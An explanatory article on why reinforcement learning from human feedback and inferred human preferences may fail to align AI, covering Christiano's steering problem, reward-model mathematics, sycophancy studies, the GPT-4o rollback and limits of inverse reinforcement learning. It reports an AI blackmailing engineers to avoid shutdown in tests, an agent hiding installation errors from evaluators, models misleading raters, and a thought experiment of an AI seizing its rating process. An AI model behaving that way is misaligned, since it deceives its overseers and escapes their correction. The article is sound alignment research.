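# Why learning from human feedback and predicted human judgements may fail to align AI

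## Steering an AI system by human judgement

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems do what their designers and users want. Nobody has managed to write down in full what people want, so many proposals let human judgement define good behaviour instead. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare a system's outputs, and training pushes the system towards outputs that people would rate highly. OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Bard and Meta's Llama 2-Chat were all trained with RLHF (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

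Other proposals rely less on ratings that people have actually given. The system predicts what a person would say if asked, or if they knew more or had a very long time to think, and acts on that prediction. Both approaches have an evaluator, the person (alone or with assistants) whose judgement sets the standard. The worry about both is that a system can satisfy the evaluator, or its own prediction of their judgement, and still do the wrong thing.

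### The steering problem

In *The steering problem*, an essay on the website Arbital, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who later helped to develop RLHF, asked how engineers could make capable machines useful. If they already had machines that predict, plan and reason as well as a person, could they use those abilities to write a program as useful as a well-motivated human who has them? Such a person can work without supervision towards goals that nobody has defined exactly. More computing power would not solve the problem, because "be as useful as possible" has no precise meaning. A machine with unlimited computing power could already predict well, since that task is precisely defined.

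Christiano gives the example of an AI that runs an academic conference. Its owners could try to specify what makes a conference good, but their requirements are so many and varied that a full specification would take very long to write, if they could write it at all. They could instead have the AI imitate successful organisers, but then it could never do better than they do, and it would probably do worse because nobody has told it which features of their work mattered and why. Or they could have it maximise their satisfaction with the conference, but then it would optimise for whatever they measured. A thorough evaluation would add greatly to the cost of the event, while a superficial one would lead the AI to tune the conference to superficial metrics.

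Every method built on ratings has a gap between what people want and what they evaluate. Christiano treats this as a problem of delegation, which also arises in ordinary employment. He says that an agent working for reward does good work only as far as the principal can check it, and that it maximises whatever the principal checks. He adds that an agent with much autonomy may find other ways to get the reward.

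To make the question precise, he imagines a particular human, Hugh, and supposes that the engineers have black boxes with Hugh's abilities. One box answers questions and never makes judgements predictably worse than Hugh's. A program is as useful as Hugh for some purpose if any project that employs copies of Hugh could use the program instead without needing much more money, time, computation or human labour, and without significant new side effects. The program should also improve as the boxes improve, ideally far past the human level.

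Christiano accepts leaving decisions to people and using machines as tools while AI systems are weak, but he expects this to break down later. If a million people must oversee a billion or a trillion machines, their wages become prohibitive. Some decisions, such as how to handle a single web search, must be made too quickly for a person to make them. Others are too hard for people to follow, and he compares the overseer to a physics undergraduate in charge of a team of world-class physicists.

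### Ratings given and judgements predicted

If people cannot review everything, a system has to extend their judgement to cases they never see. RLHF and related methods start from human ratings of things the system has already done. A person reads two answers and picks the better one, and a learned model generalises from many such choices.

The other family relies on counterfactual judgements, meaning what a person would say under conditions that do not occur. In the simplest version, an agent predicts what a helpful human would do and then does it. Christiano argues that such an agent is never more useful than a simulation of the human it imitates, and that prediction errors can make it much less useful. He also argues that predicting a person accurately is itself a superhuman skill, so if Alice does what she thinks Bob would do, the result can be worse than her own best effort, however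 clever Bob is. He prefers an agent that makes the choice its human overseer would most approve of. In a later scheme, counterfactual oversight, people review a small random share of decisions and the system predicts their verdict on each decision. More ambitious schemes rely on what someone would conclude after deliberating for far longer than anyone can.

The families overlap, since an RLHF system also acts on predictions of human approval. They differ in whether a developer can check the predictions against real judgements. A developer who doubts a predicted rating can show the output to a person and collect a real one, but can't do the same for a forecast of what that person would think after a thousand years of reflection.

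Christiano's assessment in Arbital's *The state of the steering problem* depended on the kind of machine one starts with. Given a system that answers any precise question as well as a human, he thought he had a reasonable candidate solution, but it was hard to test and relied on people behaving sensibly in very unusual situations. Given a very powerful predictor, he had a testable approach, but found it unsatisfying because it required such a predictor. For an ordinary reinforcement learner (a system that learns by trial and reward), he had a superficially plausible proposal and little idea whether it would work. Still, he wrote that the whole problem looked much easier than he had expected.

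### Black-box and white-box methods

All of those candidate solutions treat human judgement as a black box, a term that referred to the machine's abilities in the steering problem. They define right behaviour only by what people would do or say under appropriate conditions. A white-box method instead models how a person reached a judgement and tries to separate what they wanted from the mistakes they made.

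An evaluator might prefer a summary that contains a false date. On a black-box account, this preference is a mistake if the evaluator would withdraw it after enough thought and a good explanation. On a white-box account, it is a mistake because the process that produced it went wrong at an identifiable point. For example, the evaluator may have misremembered the year and rewarded the summary for matching that memory. Inverse reinforcement learning is a white-box approach, since it infers a person's goals from their behaviour by modelling that behaviour as goal-directed action plus noise and error.

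Christiano found the white-box approach more intuitively promising and acknowledged drawbacks in his own black-box approach. A system built on black-box judgement might have information showing that people are making a mistake and still not act on it, because its definition of good behaviour doesn't refer to the mistake. The black-box approach may also extract motives far more complex than the simple goals that researchers hope to find with a white-box method.

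He objected to white-box methods because he could not see how to make one work even in principle. He did not know what algorithm could classify a particular utterance as an error, even given a perfectly accurate model of a person and unlimited time to compute. He suggested testing any proposed method by asking whether the system could create a good world if its operators were simulations of young children who never age, or a dog. If the method fails for them, or the question makes no sense for them, it is unclear why the method should work for adults.

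RLHF as developers usually practise it is close to the black-box end. It largely assumes that people's choices show what they prefer, and it treats errors only as random noise.

### How reinforcement learning from human feedback works

The procedure starts from a base model, usually a language model trained to continue text from the web. Developers draw pairs of answers from it, often to the same prompt, and ask people which they prefer. Casper and colleagues trace the idea to revealed preference theory in economics, which infers what people want from what they choose. They credit a 2017 paper by Christiano and co-authors with popularising the standard method. Comparisons are popular because they are easy to give. Numerical scores carry more information, but they take more effort, and different people use the scale differently.

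The developers then fit a reward model, a learned function that predicts how highly people would rate an output. It gives every answer a single number. The usual link between those numbers and people's choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from the 1950s for ranking things by paired comparison:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

P is the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B, and r(A) and r(B) are the reward model's scores for the two answers. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), is an S-shaped function that turns any number z into a probability between 0 and 1. Here z is the difference r(A) − r(B), so equal scores give 50 per cent, a lead of one point gives about 73 per cent, and a lead of three gives about 95 per cent. Adding ten points to every answer's score would not change these probabilities. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices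 people actually made as probable as possible.

The Bradley-Terry formula assumes that people waver when two answers are close in value and seldom err when the answers are far apart. Casper and colleagues give a case where this assumption fails. Evaluators always see that action A is worth 1. They value action B at 10 in 40 per cent of cases, but in the other 60 per cent they overlook its merits and value it at 0. A therefore wins 60 per cent of the comparisons. Because the comparisons record how often A wins but not by how much, the formula places A about 0.4 points above B, although B is worth at least 4 on average by the evaluators' own numbers.

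In the last step the developers train the policy, the system seen as a rule from situations to answers, to score well on the reward model. For language models the usual objective is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is a prompt and y is the policy's answer. The reward model's score for that answer is r(x, y), and E is the average over many prompts and answers. The policy being trained is π, and π₀ is the model it started from. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far π has moved from π₀. It is the average, over answers given by π, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each answer is under π than under π₀. The number β (beta) sets how large the penalty is for a given divergence.

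The best policy under this objective multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose the starting model finds two answers equally likely and the reward model scores them two points apart. With β at 1, the trained policy gives the better-scored answer about 7 times as often as the other. With β at 0.2, the ratio is about 22,000. A low β therefore lets even small quirks of the reward model dominate what the system does, and with no penalty, language models often drift into nonsense that the reward model scores highly. A high β keeps the system close to the starting model, which was trained on web text.

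In practice, developers repeat this loop. A reward model is least reliable on outputs unlike those it learned from, and training moves the policy towards such outputs. Developers therefore collect new comparisons from the updated policy and refit the reward model.

### Where the 2023 survey placed the failures

Casper and colleagues grouped the known problems by whether they arise in the feedback, the reward model or the policy, with a short fourth group for problems in training the reward model and policy together. They also separated tractable problems, which better methodology could reasonably address within RLHF, from fundamental ones, which improvements to RLHF can ease but only a method other than RLHF could overcome. The survey's headings give the following counts.

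| Where the problem arises | Tractable | Fundamental |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | 6, among them slips by hurried or careless raters | 4, among them people's inability to judge very hard tasks even with full information |
| Reward model | 1, the expense of testing a reward model | 4, among them the use of one reward function for people who disagree |
| Policy | 4, among them a loss of variety in outputs | 2, among them policies that learn a wrong goal from correct rewards |
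| Joint training | 2, among them errors that build up as each model shapes the other's data | none |

The reward model stands out because the survey classes four of its five problems as fundamental. More careful raters would not remove those four, because they arise from turning judgements into a single score and then optimising it. The division between tractable and fundamental problems rests on argument, and the survey describes it as soft. For instance, it classes mistakes raters make in a hurry as tractable, while granting that no one can eliminate them entirely. The label "fundamental" also applies only to RLHF. The survey recommends combining RLHF with other safety measures that fail in different ways, and proposals such as amplification and debate directly address the limits of human evaluation by giving the evaluator AI help.

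The survey is now dated because it covered the language models of 2023. It described RLHF as the primary strategy for fine-tuning such models before release.

### How much human rating remains in 2026

Large numbers of people still rate AI outputs. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, used leaked internal documents to describe how people read real ChatGPT conversations to improve OpenAI's models. The reviewers score several versions of a response from one to seven, according to International Business Times' *Inside Project Lily*, and steer the chatbot towards targets such as less flattery and fewer emojis. Lily employs hundreds of contractors. OpenAI's projects can include more than ten thousand, according to an internal document cited by Cox (2026) in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*. The contractors are not allowed to use AI for the work, and some have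 been fired for doing so, which suggests that the buyers want specifically human judgement. But the number of contractors does not show how much of the training signal comes from them.

Anthropic's documents show a mixture of human and AI feedback. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 2026, Anthropic lists "preference selection" among the tasks of its paid crowd workers. It also says that the later training aims to make the models behave in line with Claude's constitution, a long text that sets out the values the company wants the model to have. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, mentions preference data used in reinforcement learning but does not specify whose preferences they are, and some may well be a machine's. When Anthropic published the current constitution in January, it explained that Claude uses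 the text to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses. Claude also criticises and revises its own answers by those principles, so that training does not rely solely on human feedback (Fortune, 2026).

*Teaching Claude why* gives Anthropic's reason for the shift. When the company trained the Claude 4 models, the vast majority of its alignment training was standard RLHF on chat conversations, with no examples of a model using tools to act by itself. That had been enough for chatbots, but in fictional test scenarios where the model did act by itself, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed engineers to avoid shutdown in up to 96 per cent of trials. Anthropic now attributes this largely to tendencies from pretraining that later training failed to discourage. In one experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories of well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65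 to 19 per cent, although none of that material resembled the test. These results come from Anthropic's own tests, and the company concedes that its audits cannot yet rule out catastrophic actions by a model.

For mathematics and code, developers can often replace an evaluator's opinion of each answer with a program that compares the answer with a known solution or runs the code against tests. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) distinguishes this practice, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, from RLHF and from rewards based on rubrics, in which an AI judge scores a response against written criteria and combines the marks into one number. Rubrics extend automatic grading to open-ended tasks but depend heavily on the quality of the judge.

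The third step of RLHF stays largely the same under these changes. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) include the same kind of penalty for drifting from a reference model when they write out a widely used training objective for reasoning systems, and they treat the source of the reward as a separate choice. They also point out that human influence remains when nobody rates the individual answer, through the reference solution, the test suite, or the judgements from which an automatic evaluator took its criteria. Where no exact check exists, they regard the scores of AI judges as proxies for the intended objective, like the scores of learned reward models. An AI that grades an essay by written principles is still predicting how the people who wrote those principles would judge it.

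## Errors and blind spots in human ratings

A reward model can tolerate many mistakes if they are random. If answer A is better than answer B, but each rater has a 30 per cent chance of choosing B by mistake, A will have roughly 70 votes after 100 comparisons. After 10,000, its share will almost certainly be within about a point of 70 per cent. The mistakes shrink the gap between the two scores, but A still scores higher. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick and colleagues (2017) trained a network on images of handwritten digits after adding 100 randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled one. The network still classified more than 90 per cent of new digits correctly.

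Suppose that raters compare two answers, A and B. B makes a false claim with great confidence, and 60 per cent of raters believe it and choose B. The chance that A wins the majority by luck is about 2 per cent with 100 comparisons and practically zero with 10,000. More data makes the reward model more likely to learn the wrong ranking, because it is trained to predict what raters choose, and most of them choose B.

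In point 20 of his 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be fatal, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argues that people's errors are regular enough to describe compactly, so the best explanation of their ratings includes the errors. He concludes that a system that perfectly learned and maximised the ratings people assign would kill them.

### Answers that look good

RLHF adds a difficulty because people rate the system's own outputs, some of which will misrepresent something by accident. Raters mark down the misrepresentations they notice and reward the ones they miss, so over many rounds training favours answers that only look good. Eli Tyre sets out this argument in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a 2023 dialogue with the alignment researcher John Wentworth. In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and co-authors reported a real case in which RLHF made models better at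 misleading raters who had little time.

Tyre considers having people score a fixed set of descriptions, taken from fiction or news reports, so that no system learns from their reactions to its own work. But developers would then train a system against a reward model based on those scores, and the system would exploit the reward model's mistakes instead of the raters'.

He accepts all this but doubts that it is lethal. He asks why people should lose more than a little value in a few places if a reward model is slightly off in a predictable direction. Wentworth replies that a reward model which is slightly wrong everywhere would be fine, but he thinks human ratings are wildly wrong in many situations, and that a powerful system will create situations nobody has rated. For example, queues might fill 95 per cent of a day at a theme park but only 30 per cent of the memory of it, and people badly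 misjudge how much a long commute will affect their happiness.

Tyre's better objection is that a trillion examples of happy and unhappy situations might specify the concept of happiness in every way that matters. Wentworth expects an AI to form a roughly human concept of happiness even without labels, but he doubts that training on ratings would make it pursue happiness. When the action that gets the highest rating isn't the one that makes people happiest, pursuing ratings earns more reward, so the system ends up aiming at the rating process. With enough power, it could lock its raters into mechanical suits that press the thumbs-up button, or take over the rating software and fill its database with approvals.

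Tyre says raters would surely punish an AI system that attacked simulated raters. Wentworth answers that a system with an accurate model of its training would refrain from attacking in a simulation, because it would expect the real raters to mark it down. The same reasoning would favour attacking the real raters once the system was able to. It would not need long-term plans or any explicit intention to deceive.

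Much depends on how far the system generalises. Tyre wants penalties for stabbing, shooting and freezing people to produce a general aversion to violating anyone's bodily autonomy. If the system generalises too little, it may avoid knives with pine handles but still use one with a birch handle. If it generalises too far, it will work out that every penalty came from a rating process and aim at that process instead. Tyre suspects that simple aversions to hurting people could form early in training, before the system has a detailed picture of its raters, and then persist. He considers GPT-4 fairly general, but guesses that it works more like a pile of heuristics than the explicit search over plans that Wentworth has in mind. He ends up accepting the argument as a good guess about superintelligence, but still expects to be surprised.

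Some commenters disputed how much optimisation to assume. One found the optimistic view sensible for chatbots trained by imitation and RLHF, but not for systems that look for new information and build on it. Another cited theorems he had proved with Drake Thomas, which show that extreme selection for a flawed proxy can still yield unlimited real value if extreme value is easier to reach than extreme error. He conceded that this result relies on the strong assumption that value and error are independent. The penalty for straying from the starting model may also discourage threats to raters more than flattery, since threats would probably lie much further from ordinary text. The selection effect requires only a rater who misses things, but the lethal outcome also requires a system that aims at the ratings themselves and has the power to seize them. The dialogue does not show that RLHF produces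 such a system.

### What the evaluator cannot see

Careful, unbiased raters can also make mistakes. In a robotics experiment that Casper and colleagues describe, people trained a robotic hand to grasp an object by judging flat images. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, because on the screen this looked the same as moving towards the object. The same problem arises when software agents work on web pages and files that the user never opens.

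Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give a mathematical account of this. An agent passes through a sequence of states s, and G(s) is its true return, the total reward along the way. The evaluator sees only some observations o. They form a belief B(s | o), which gives a probability to each sequence that might lie behind the observations, and judge by the average return under that belief:

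(B·G)(o) = Σ B(s | o) · G(s)

When the evaluator compares two sets of observations, the sigmoid rule from RLHF applies to these averages. But the developers run ordinary RLHF as though the evaluator saw everything. If each state always produces the same observation, RLHF learns G_obs(s), the value of (B·G) for whatever the evaluator sees when s happens. G_obs measures how good a sequence looks to the evaluator, rather than how good it is, which is G. The trained policy maximises its average G_obs, called J_obs, but the developers wanted it to maximise its average G, called J.

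The evaluator can err in two directions. The overestimation error of a sequence is max(0, G_obs − G), and the underestimation error is max(0, G − G_obs). Write E⁺ and E⁻ for a policy's averages of these errors. The paper then defines two faults relative to a reference policy, here the one that is truly best:

- Deceptive inflation: the policy has a higher E⁺ and a higher J_obs. It looks better partly because the evaluator overrates it more. The definition makes no reference to intentions.
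- Overjustification: the policy has a lower E⁻ and a lower J. It corrects the evaluator's low opinion, but at a cost in real value. A doctoral student does this by spending a whole weekly meeting on last week's work when 15 minutes would do, which leaves no time to discuss what comes next.

Lang and colleagues prove that if RLHF prefers some policy to the truly best one, that policy must show at least one of these faults. By definition, J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻. The preferred policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the best policy, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be larger. It therefore has more overestimation, less underestimation, or both.

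The model overstates the abilities of evaluators, since real people do not compute averages over all possible histories. If an evaluator knew exactly which policy they were judging and reasoned perfectly, J_obs would equal J and the problem would disappear.

### The hidden error message

In the paper's main example, an agent installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for general computing on graphics cards. It earns 1 point for the drivers and another 10 if CUDA works, but loses 5 if the CUDA installation fails. The agent can also add an instruction that discards error messages, in which case a failure loses it 6 points instead of 5. The evaluator sees only the log. If the log shows the drivers but has no line about CUDA, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent stopped there or tried, failed and hid the error.

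Suppose CUDA works half the time, and the evaluator thinks a silent log has a 50 per cent chance of hiding a failure. Stopping is worth 1 and a hidden failure −5, so the evaluator values a silent log at their average, −2. An open failure is worth −4, and the evaluator values it correctly. Hiding the error therefore makes a failure look two points better, although the outcome is one point worse. The table uses the paper's formulas for this case and for a second one, in which CUDA rarely works and the evaluator is very suspicious.

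| After installing the drivers | True value, 50% success and 50% suspicion | Apparent value | True value, 10% success and 90% suspicion | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Install CUDA and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Install CUDA and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

RLHF picks the policy that hides errors (deceptive inflation) whenever the evaluator puts the probability that a silent log conceals a failure below five in six, or about 83 per cent. An evaluator who thinks that a silent log probably conceals a failure can therefore still train the agent to conceal failures.

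Making raters more suspicious does not always help. At 90 per cent suspicion, the agent no longer hides errors, but if CUDA works only one time in ten, it should stop after installing the drivers. Raters this suspicious mistake stopping for a concealed failure. RLHF therefore trains the agent to attempt CUDA with errors visible, which will probably fail and scores 3.5 points lower than stopping. This is called overjustification. When the chance of success is above zero but below one third, no level of suspicion leads RLHF to the right policy.

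In a companion example, the agent installs the Python programming language and then, optionally, NumPy, a library for numerical work. A successful NumPy installation leaves no trace unless the agent asks for a long log, which the evaluator dislikes reading. If the installation has a 50 per cent chance of success, the agent should attempt it without the log. But an evaluator who is 90 per cent sure that silence means success trains the agent to skip the installation, because the evaluator will probably assume it succeeded, while one who is only 10 per cent sure trains the agent to print the log. In tests of both examples with a simulated evaluator, the agent's behaviour changed where the formulas predicted, except in four settings of the NumPy example.

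### When the true reward cannot be recovered

Developers might do better if they knew what evaluators believe and allowed for it. Lang and colleagues give them perfect knowledge of those beliefs and unlimited comparisons, and ask which return functions fit the feedback. Two return functions produce identical feedback if, apart from a constant, their difference averages to zero under the evaluator's belief for every possible observation. In the paper's notation the remaining ambiguity is

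ker B ∩ im Γ

ker B is the set of changes to returns that average to zero in this way. Γ turns rewards for single states into returns for whole sequences, so im Γ is the set of changes that some reward function could produce. If zero is the only change in both sets, the feedback determines the true return up to a constant, which never affects the best policy. Otherwise, no amount of data can distinguish the true return from other returns that fit the feedback equally well.

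The CUDA example leaves such an ambiguity. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. If the evaluator finds the two cases equally likely, a reward function could add 100 points to success with suppression and subtract 100 from success without it, without changing any of the evaluator's choices. A system that learned this reward function would suppress errors, even though its developers had modelled the evaluator correctly. The NumPy example has no such ambiguity, because developers can infer the value of stopping after Python from other logs and then use the average to work out the value of a quiet success.

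Ordinary RLHF failed in all four test settings. A learner that took the evaluator's beliefs into account found the best policy in three of them, but still hid errors in the fourth, a CUDA setting. One of the three successes was attributed to luck, because the theory left an ambiguity there too. A proof shows that small mistakes about the evaluator's beliefs cause only small mistakes in the inferred return, but it covers only cases without ambiguity. The tests were also toy problems with about seven states, so the beliefs could be written out as a table, whereas nobody can write down a person's probabilities for every history of a large computer system.

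In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) try to remove that obstacle. They suppose people think in features, such as "the hand grasped the ball" or "the proof is correct". Each feature has a value to the evaluator, a true strength in what happened, and a strength the evaluator believes it has. If someone praises a robot hand that only seemed to grasp a ball, a learner that accounts for the illusion can attribute the praise to grasping and train the robot to actually grasp the ball.

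Ratings leave some ambiguity about what evaluators value when the evaluators' beliefs do not vary enough. For example, if an evaluator believes every program is exactly as secure as it is readable, we cannot tell from their ratings how much they value security by itself. Lang and Forré call a belief model complete when this ambiguity vanishes. A sufficient condition is that the true feature strengths of every possible behaviour are a weighted sum (negative weights allowed) of the feature strengths that evaluators believe are present when they see various observations.

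Developers would not know the evaluator's features either, but the paper shows that they can use a different model if it "covers" the true one, meaning it can reproduce every combination of values and feedback that the true model allows. If the covering model is also complete, developers can recover the true return without knowing how the evaluator thinks. In one worked example, a hand must press a button on a two-by-two grid while the evaluator watches from below, so one dimension is hidden. The resulting ambiguity remains unless the model includes the assumption that the evaluator doesn't care which way round the scene is.

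Lang and Forré make a preliminary proposal that large AI models might supply the features for a covering model, because researchers can already translate parts of these models' internal representations into concepts that people recognise. Their paper is theoretical and leaves open whether a real model's features would cover a real person's.

### Measured biases

People also miss errors that are in plain view. Casper and colleagues cite a 2022 study by William Saunders and co-authors in which evaluators with unlimited time missed over half of the critical errors in machine-written summaries. Raters can also share mistakes. For example, when their instructions ask for text that satisfies certain constraints, they may come to prefer evasive answers with little content.

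*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) is the main early study of sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of the truth. Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 label how the two answers differed in each of about 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's preference data, then fitted a statistical model to find out which differences predicted people's choices. The model correctly predicted about 71 per cent of the comparisons that were not used to fit it, and agreement with the user's stated views was among its strongest predictors. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen, so the raters were not simply rewarding flattery.

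Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked crowdworkers to give an overall score and to mark specific kinds of error. The overall scores gave too little weight to factual errors. When the researchers varied how assertively models wrote, annotators missed some of the factual errors in the assertive answers. Length also influences ratings. Singhal and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, replaced the learned reward with one based only on length, and this reproduced most of the improvement from RLHF in their tests.

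Those experiments used models from 2023, but a more recent study also found that people prefer agreement. Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that eleven leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than other people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives, people rated the sycophantic answers as higher in quality and were more willing to use that model again. They also became less willing to repair the conflict. A developer who trained a model on those quality ratings would be training it to be sycophantic. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, argue that researchers have barely examined the cognitive and social properties of such judgements, even though every stage of alignment training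 depends on these judgements.

### The GPT-4o rollback

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and users found that the new version flattered them and endorsed poor ideas. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on 27 April to limit the damage and began restoring an earlier version the next day. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, published on 29 April, the company attributed the behaviour to relying too much on short-term feedback.

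OpenAI gave a fuller account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The model update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company did not publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the thumbs data, so this remains an informed diagnosis.

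The update had passed its automated evaluations, and users in a small trial seemed to like it, though some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update based on the other results. A trial that measures whether users like a model is poorly suited to detecting sycophancy, because users often like sycophantic answers. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the metrics looked good.

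### Better conditions for rating

Ordinary care can reduce many of these errors. Casper and colleagues note that companies often pay evaluators per example, which encourages them to cut corners, and they class both haste and missing information as tractable problems. Lang and colleagues advise developers to make sure evaluators see the full state of the environment. Where that costs too much, developers could combine a few expensive judgements based on full information with many cheap ones.

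Training raters also helps. In an early OpenAI project on summaries, the labellers' idea of quality differed from the researchers', and the system learned to write the kind of summary the labellers preferred. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon and colleagues (2020) trained their labellers, monitored them and answered their questions throughout. The labellers then agreed with the researchers about 77 per cent of the time, roughly as often as the researchers agreed with one another. Training of this kind teaches labellers the researchers' standards, including any blind spots the researchers have.

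AI critiques can help people find some of the flaws they would otherwise overlook. When Saunders and colleagues gave evaluators criticisms written by a model, the evaluators found about 50 per cent more flaws in summaries. McAleese and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a model to criticise computer code. For naturally occurring bugs, reviewers preferred its critiques to those of human contractors in 63 per cent of cases. The model also reported bugs that did not exist, which could mislead raters. People working with it caught about as many bugs as the model alone and raised fewer false alarms. The researchers could count how many bugs each reviewer missed because contractors had planted many of them, but no such count is possible when a system's work is too difficult for any of its checkers to judge.

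## Inferring what people want from mistaken choices

Evaluators make mistakes even under better conditions. White-box methods try to correct for those mistakes and infer the evaluators' goals. A system that could do this might watch a beginner lose at chess, work out that she wanted to win, and help her play better than she can on her own.

### From behaviour back to goals

In ordinary reinforcement learning, developers supply a reward and the system learns how to behave. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the system observes behaviour, such as an expert parking a car, and looks for a reward function that would explain it. If developers only want the car to park well, the inferred reward doesn't have to match the driver's real aims. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) focus on a more demanding use of IRL, which is to find out what a person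 wants.

For that, the system needs a behavioural model, a rule that states what someone with given goals would do. The simplest rule is that people always choose the best option, but then a single slip counts as proof that they wanted the result. A common alternative, called Boltzmann rationality, assumes that people choose better options with exponentially higher probability:

P(a | s) ∝ e^(β · Q(s, a))

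Here s is the situation and a is an action. Q(s, a) is the total reward the person can expect if she takes that action and does as well as possible afterwards. The sign ∝ means the probabilities are these exponentials rescaled to sum to one. The number β sets how reliably she chooses well. She chooses at random when β is zero, and comes closer to always taking the best action as it grows. With two actions, the formula reduces to the sigmoid rule that RLHF applies to comparisons, so RLHF makes the same assumption about human error.

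The system then searches for rewards that would make the observed choices probable. This works well when mistakes are random. But people also make systematic mistakes, such as giving too little weight to the future or overestimating their control over chance events.

### Complete data would not be enough

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Christiano develops his objection to white-box methods. He imagines having unlimited computing power and a lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The task is to find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. He thought this problem was wide open, and still very hard even when the person makes simple decisions in a toy universe.

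A system that followed the lookup table would only imitate the person. To do better than she does, it needs a model of her errors to identify which parts of her behaviour to discard. The usual methods of machine learning cannot supply this model, because they evaluate models by how well they predict, and two models can predict the same behaviour equally well while classifying different parts of it as mistakes.

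Christiano doubts that describing human error is any easier than describing all human behaviour. Asking what the brain optimises doesn't help, because the most likely principled answer is something like reproductive success. He expects ordinary progress in AI to produce good predictions of human behaviour, but those predictions wouldn't solve this problem. Cognitive science might eventually answer the question, but he thinks it will more likely show that the question was badly defined.

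### One losing move, five explanations

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) formalises a similar worry as a theorem. It describes a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns goals into behaviour and contains all of the person's rationality, ignorance and bias. Applying the planner to the reward gives the person's policy, π = p(R). The system is given π exactly and has to recover p and R.

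A person's behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function. For any reward function, there is a planner that ignores it and outputs the person's actual policy π, and this pair fits everything the person does.

Suppose a chess player has a winning move but instead puts her queen where her opponent can take it, and loses. Each explanation below fits this move and every other move she would ever make.

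| What she wants | How she plans | What a system serving that goal would do |
|---|---|---|
| To win (R) | Sensibly, but she misses some threats (p) | Suggest the winning move |
| To lose (−R) | She reverses her goal, then plans as in the first row (−p) | Help her lose |
| To make exactly the moves she makes | She picks the move with the highest immediate reward | Recommend the moves she would make anyway |
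| To avoid exactly the moves she makes | She picks the move with the lowest immediate reward | Recommend any other move |
| Nothing | She makes these moves whatever her goals are | Treat all moves as equally good |

The second row works because Armstrong and Mindermann define the reversed planner by −p(R) = p(−R). Applying it to the reversed reward gives −p(−R) = p(R) = π, so the two reversals cancel. In the third row, the reward function gives 1 point to the move π would make and 0 to all others, so a planner that maximises immediate reward reproduces π. The fourth row reverses both the planner and the reward from the third. In the last row, the reward is zero everywhere, and the planner alone produces π.

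Researchers already knew that IRL leaves some ambiguity, since doubling every reward, for example, does not change the best behaviour. Watching the person in more environments can resolve some of the more serious ambiguities, but more chess games would not separate these five explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply a theorem about corrupted rewards by Tom Everitt and co-authors. Whatever policy the system follows, there is some reward function under which it loses at least half as much as the worst policy could lose under any reward function. The system cannot rule out that reward function, because every reward function fits the person's behaviour.

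### Why simplicity does not pick the right explanation

Scientists also face endless theories that fit their data, and they prefer the simple ones. A player who wants to lose and plans backwards seems contrived, so a preference for simplicity might be expected to eliminate her. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest program that outputs it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. Their argument has three steps:

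1. A program that outputs a planner and a reward needs only one more instruction, "apply the planner to the reward", to output the policy. No explanation that fits can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. A programmer can build each of the last three rows from the policy with a few lines of code. For example, the reward in the third row is "run the policy on this position, and return 1 if it makes this move and 0 if it does not". These explanations are therefore close to the simplest possible.
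3. Reversing the sensible explanation takes two minus signs, so wanting to win and wanting to lose are almost equally complex.

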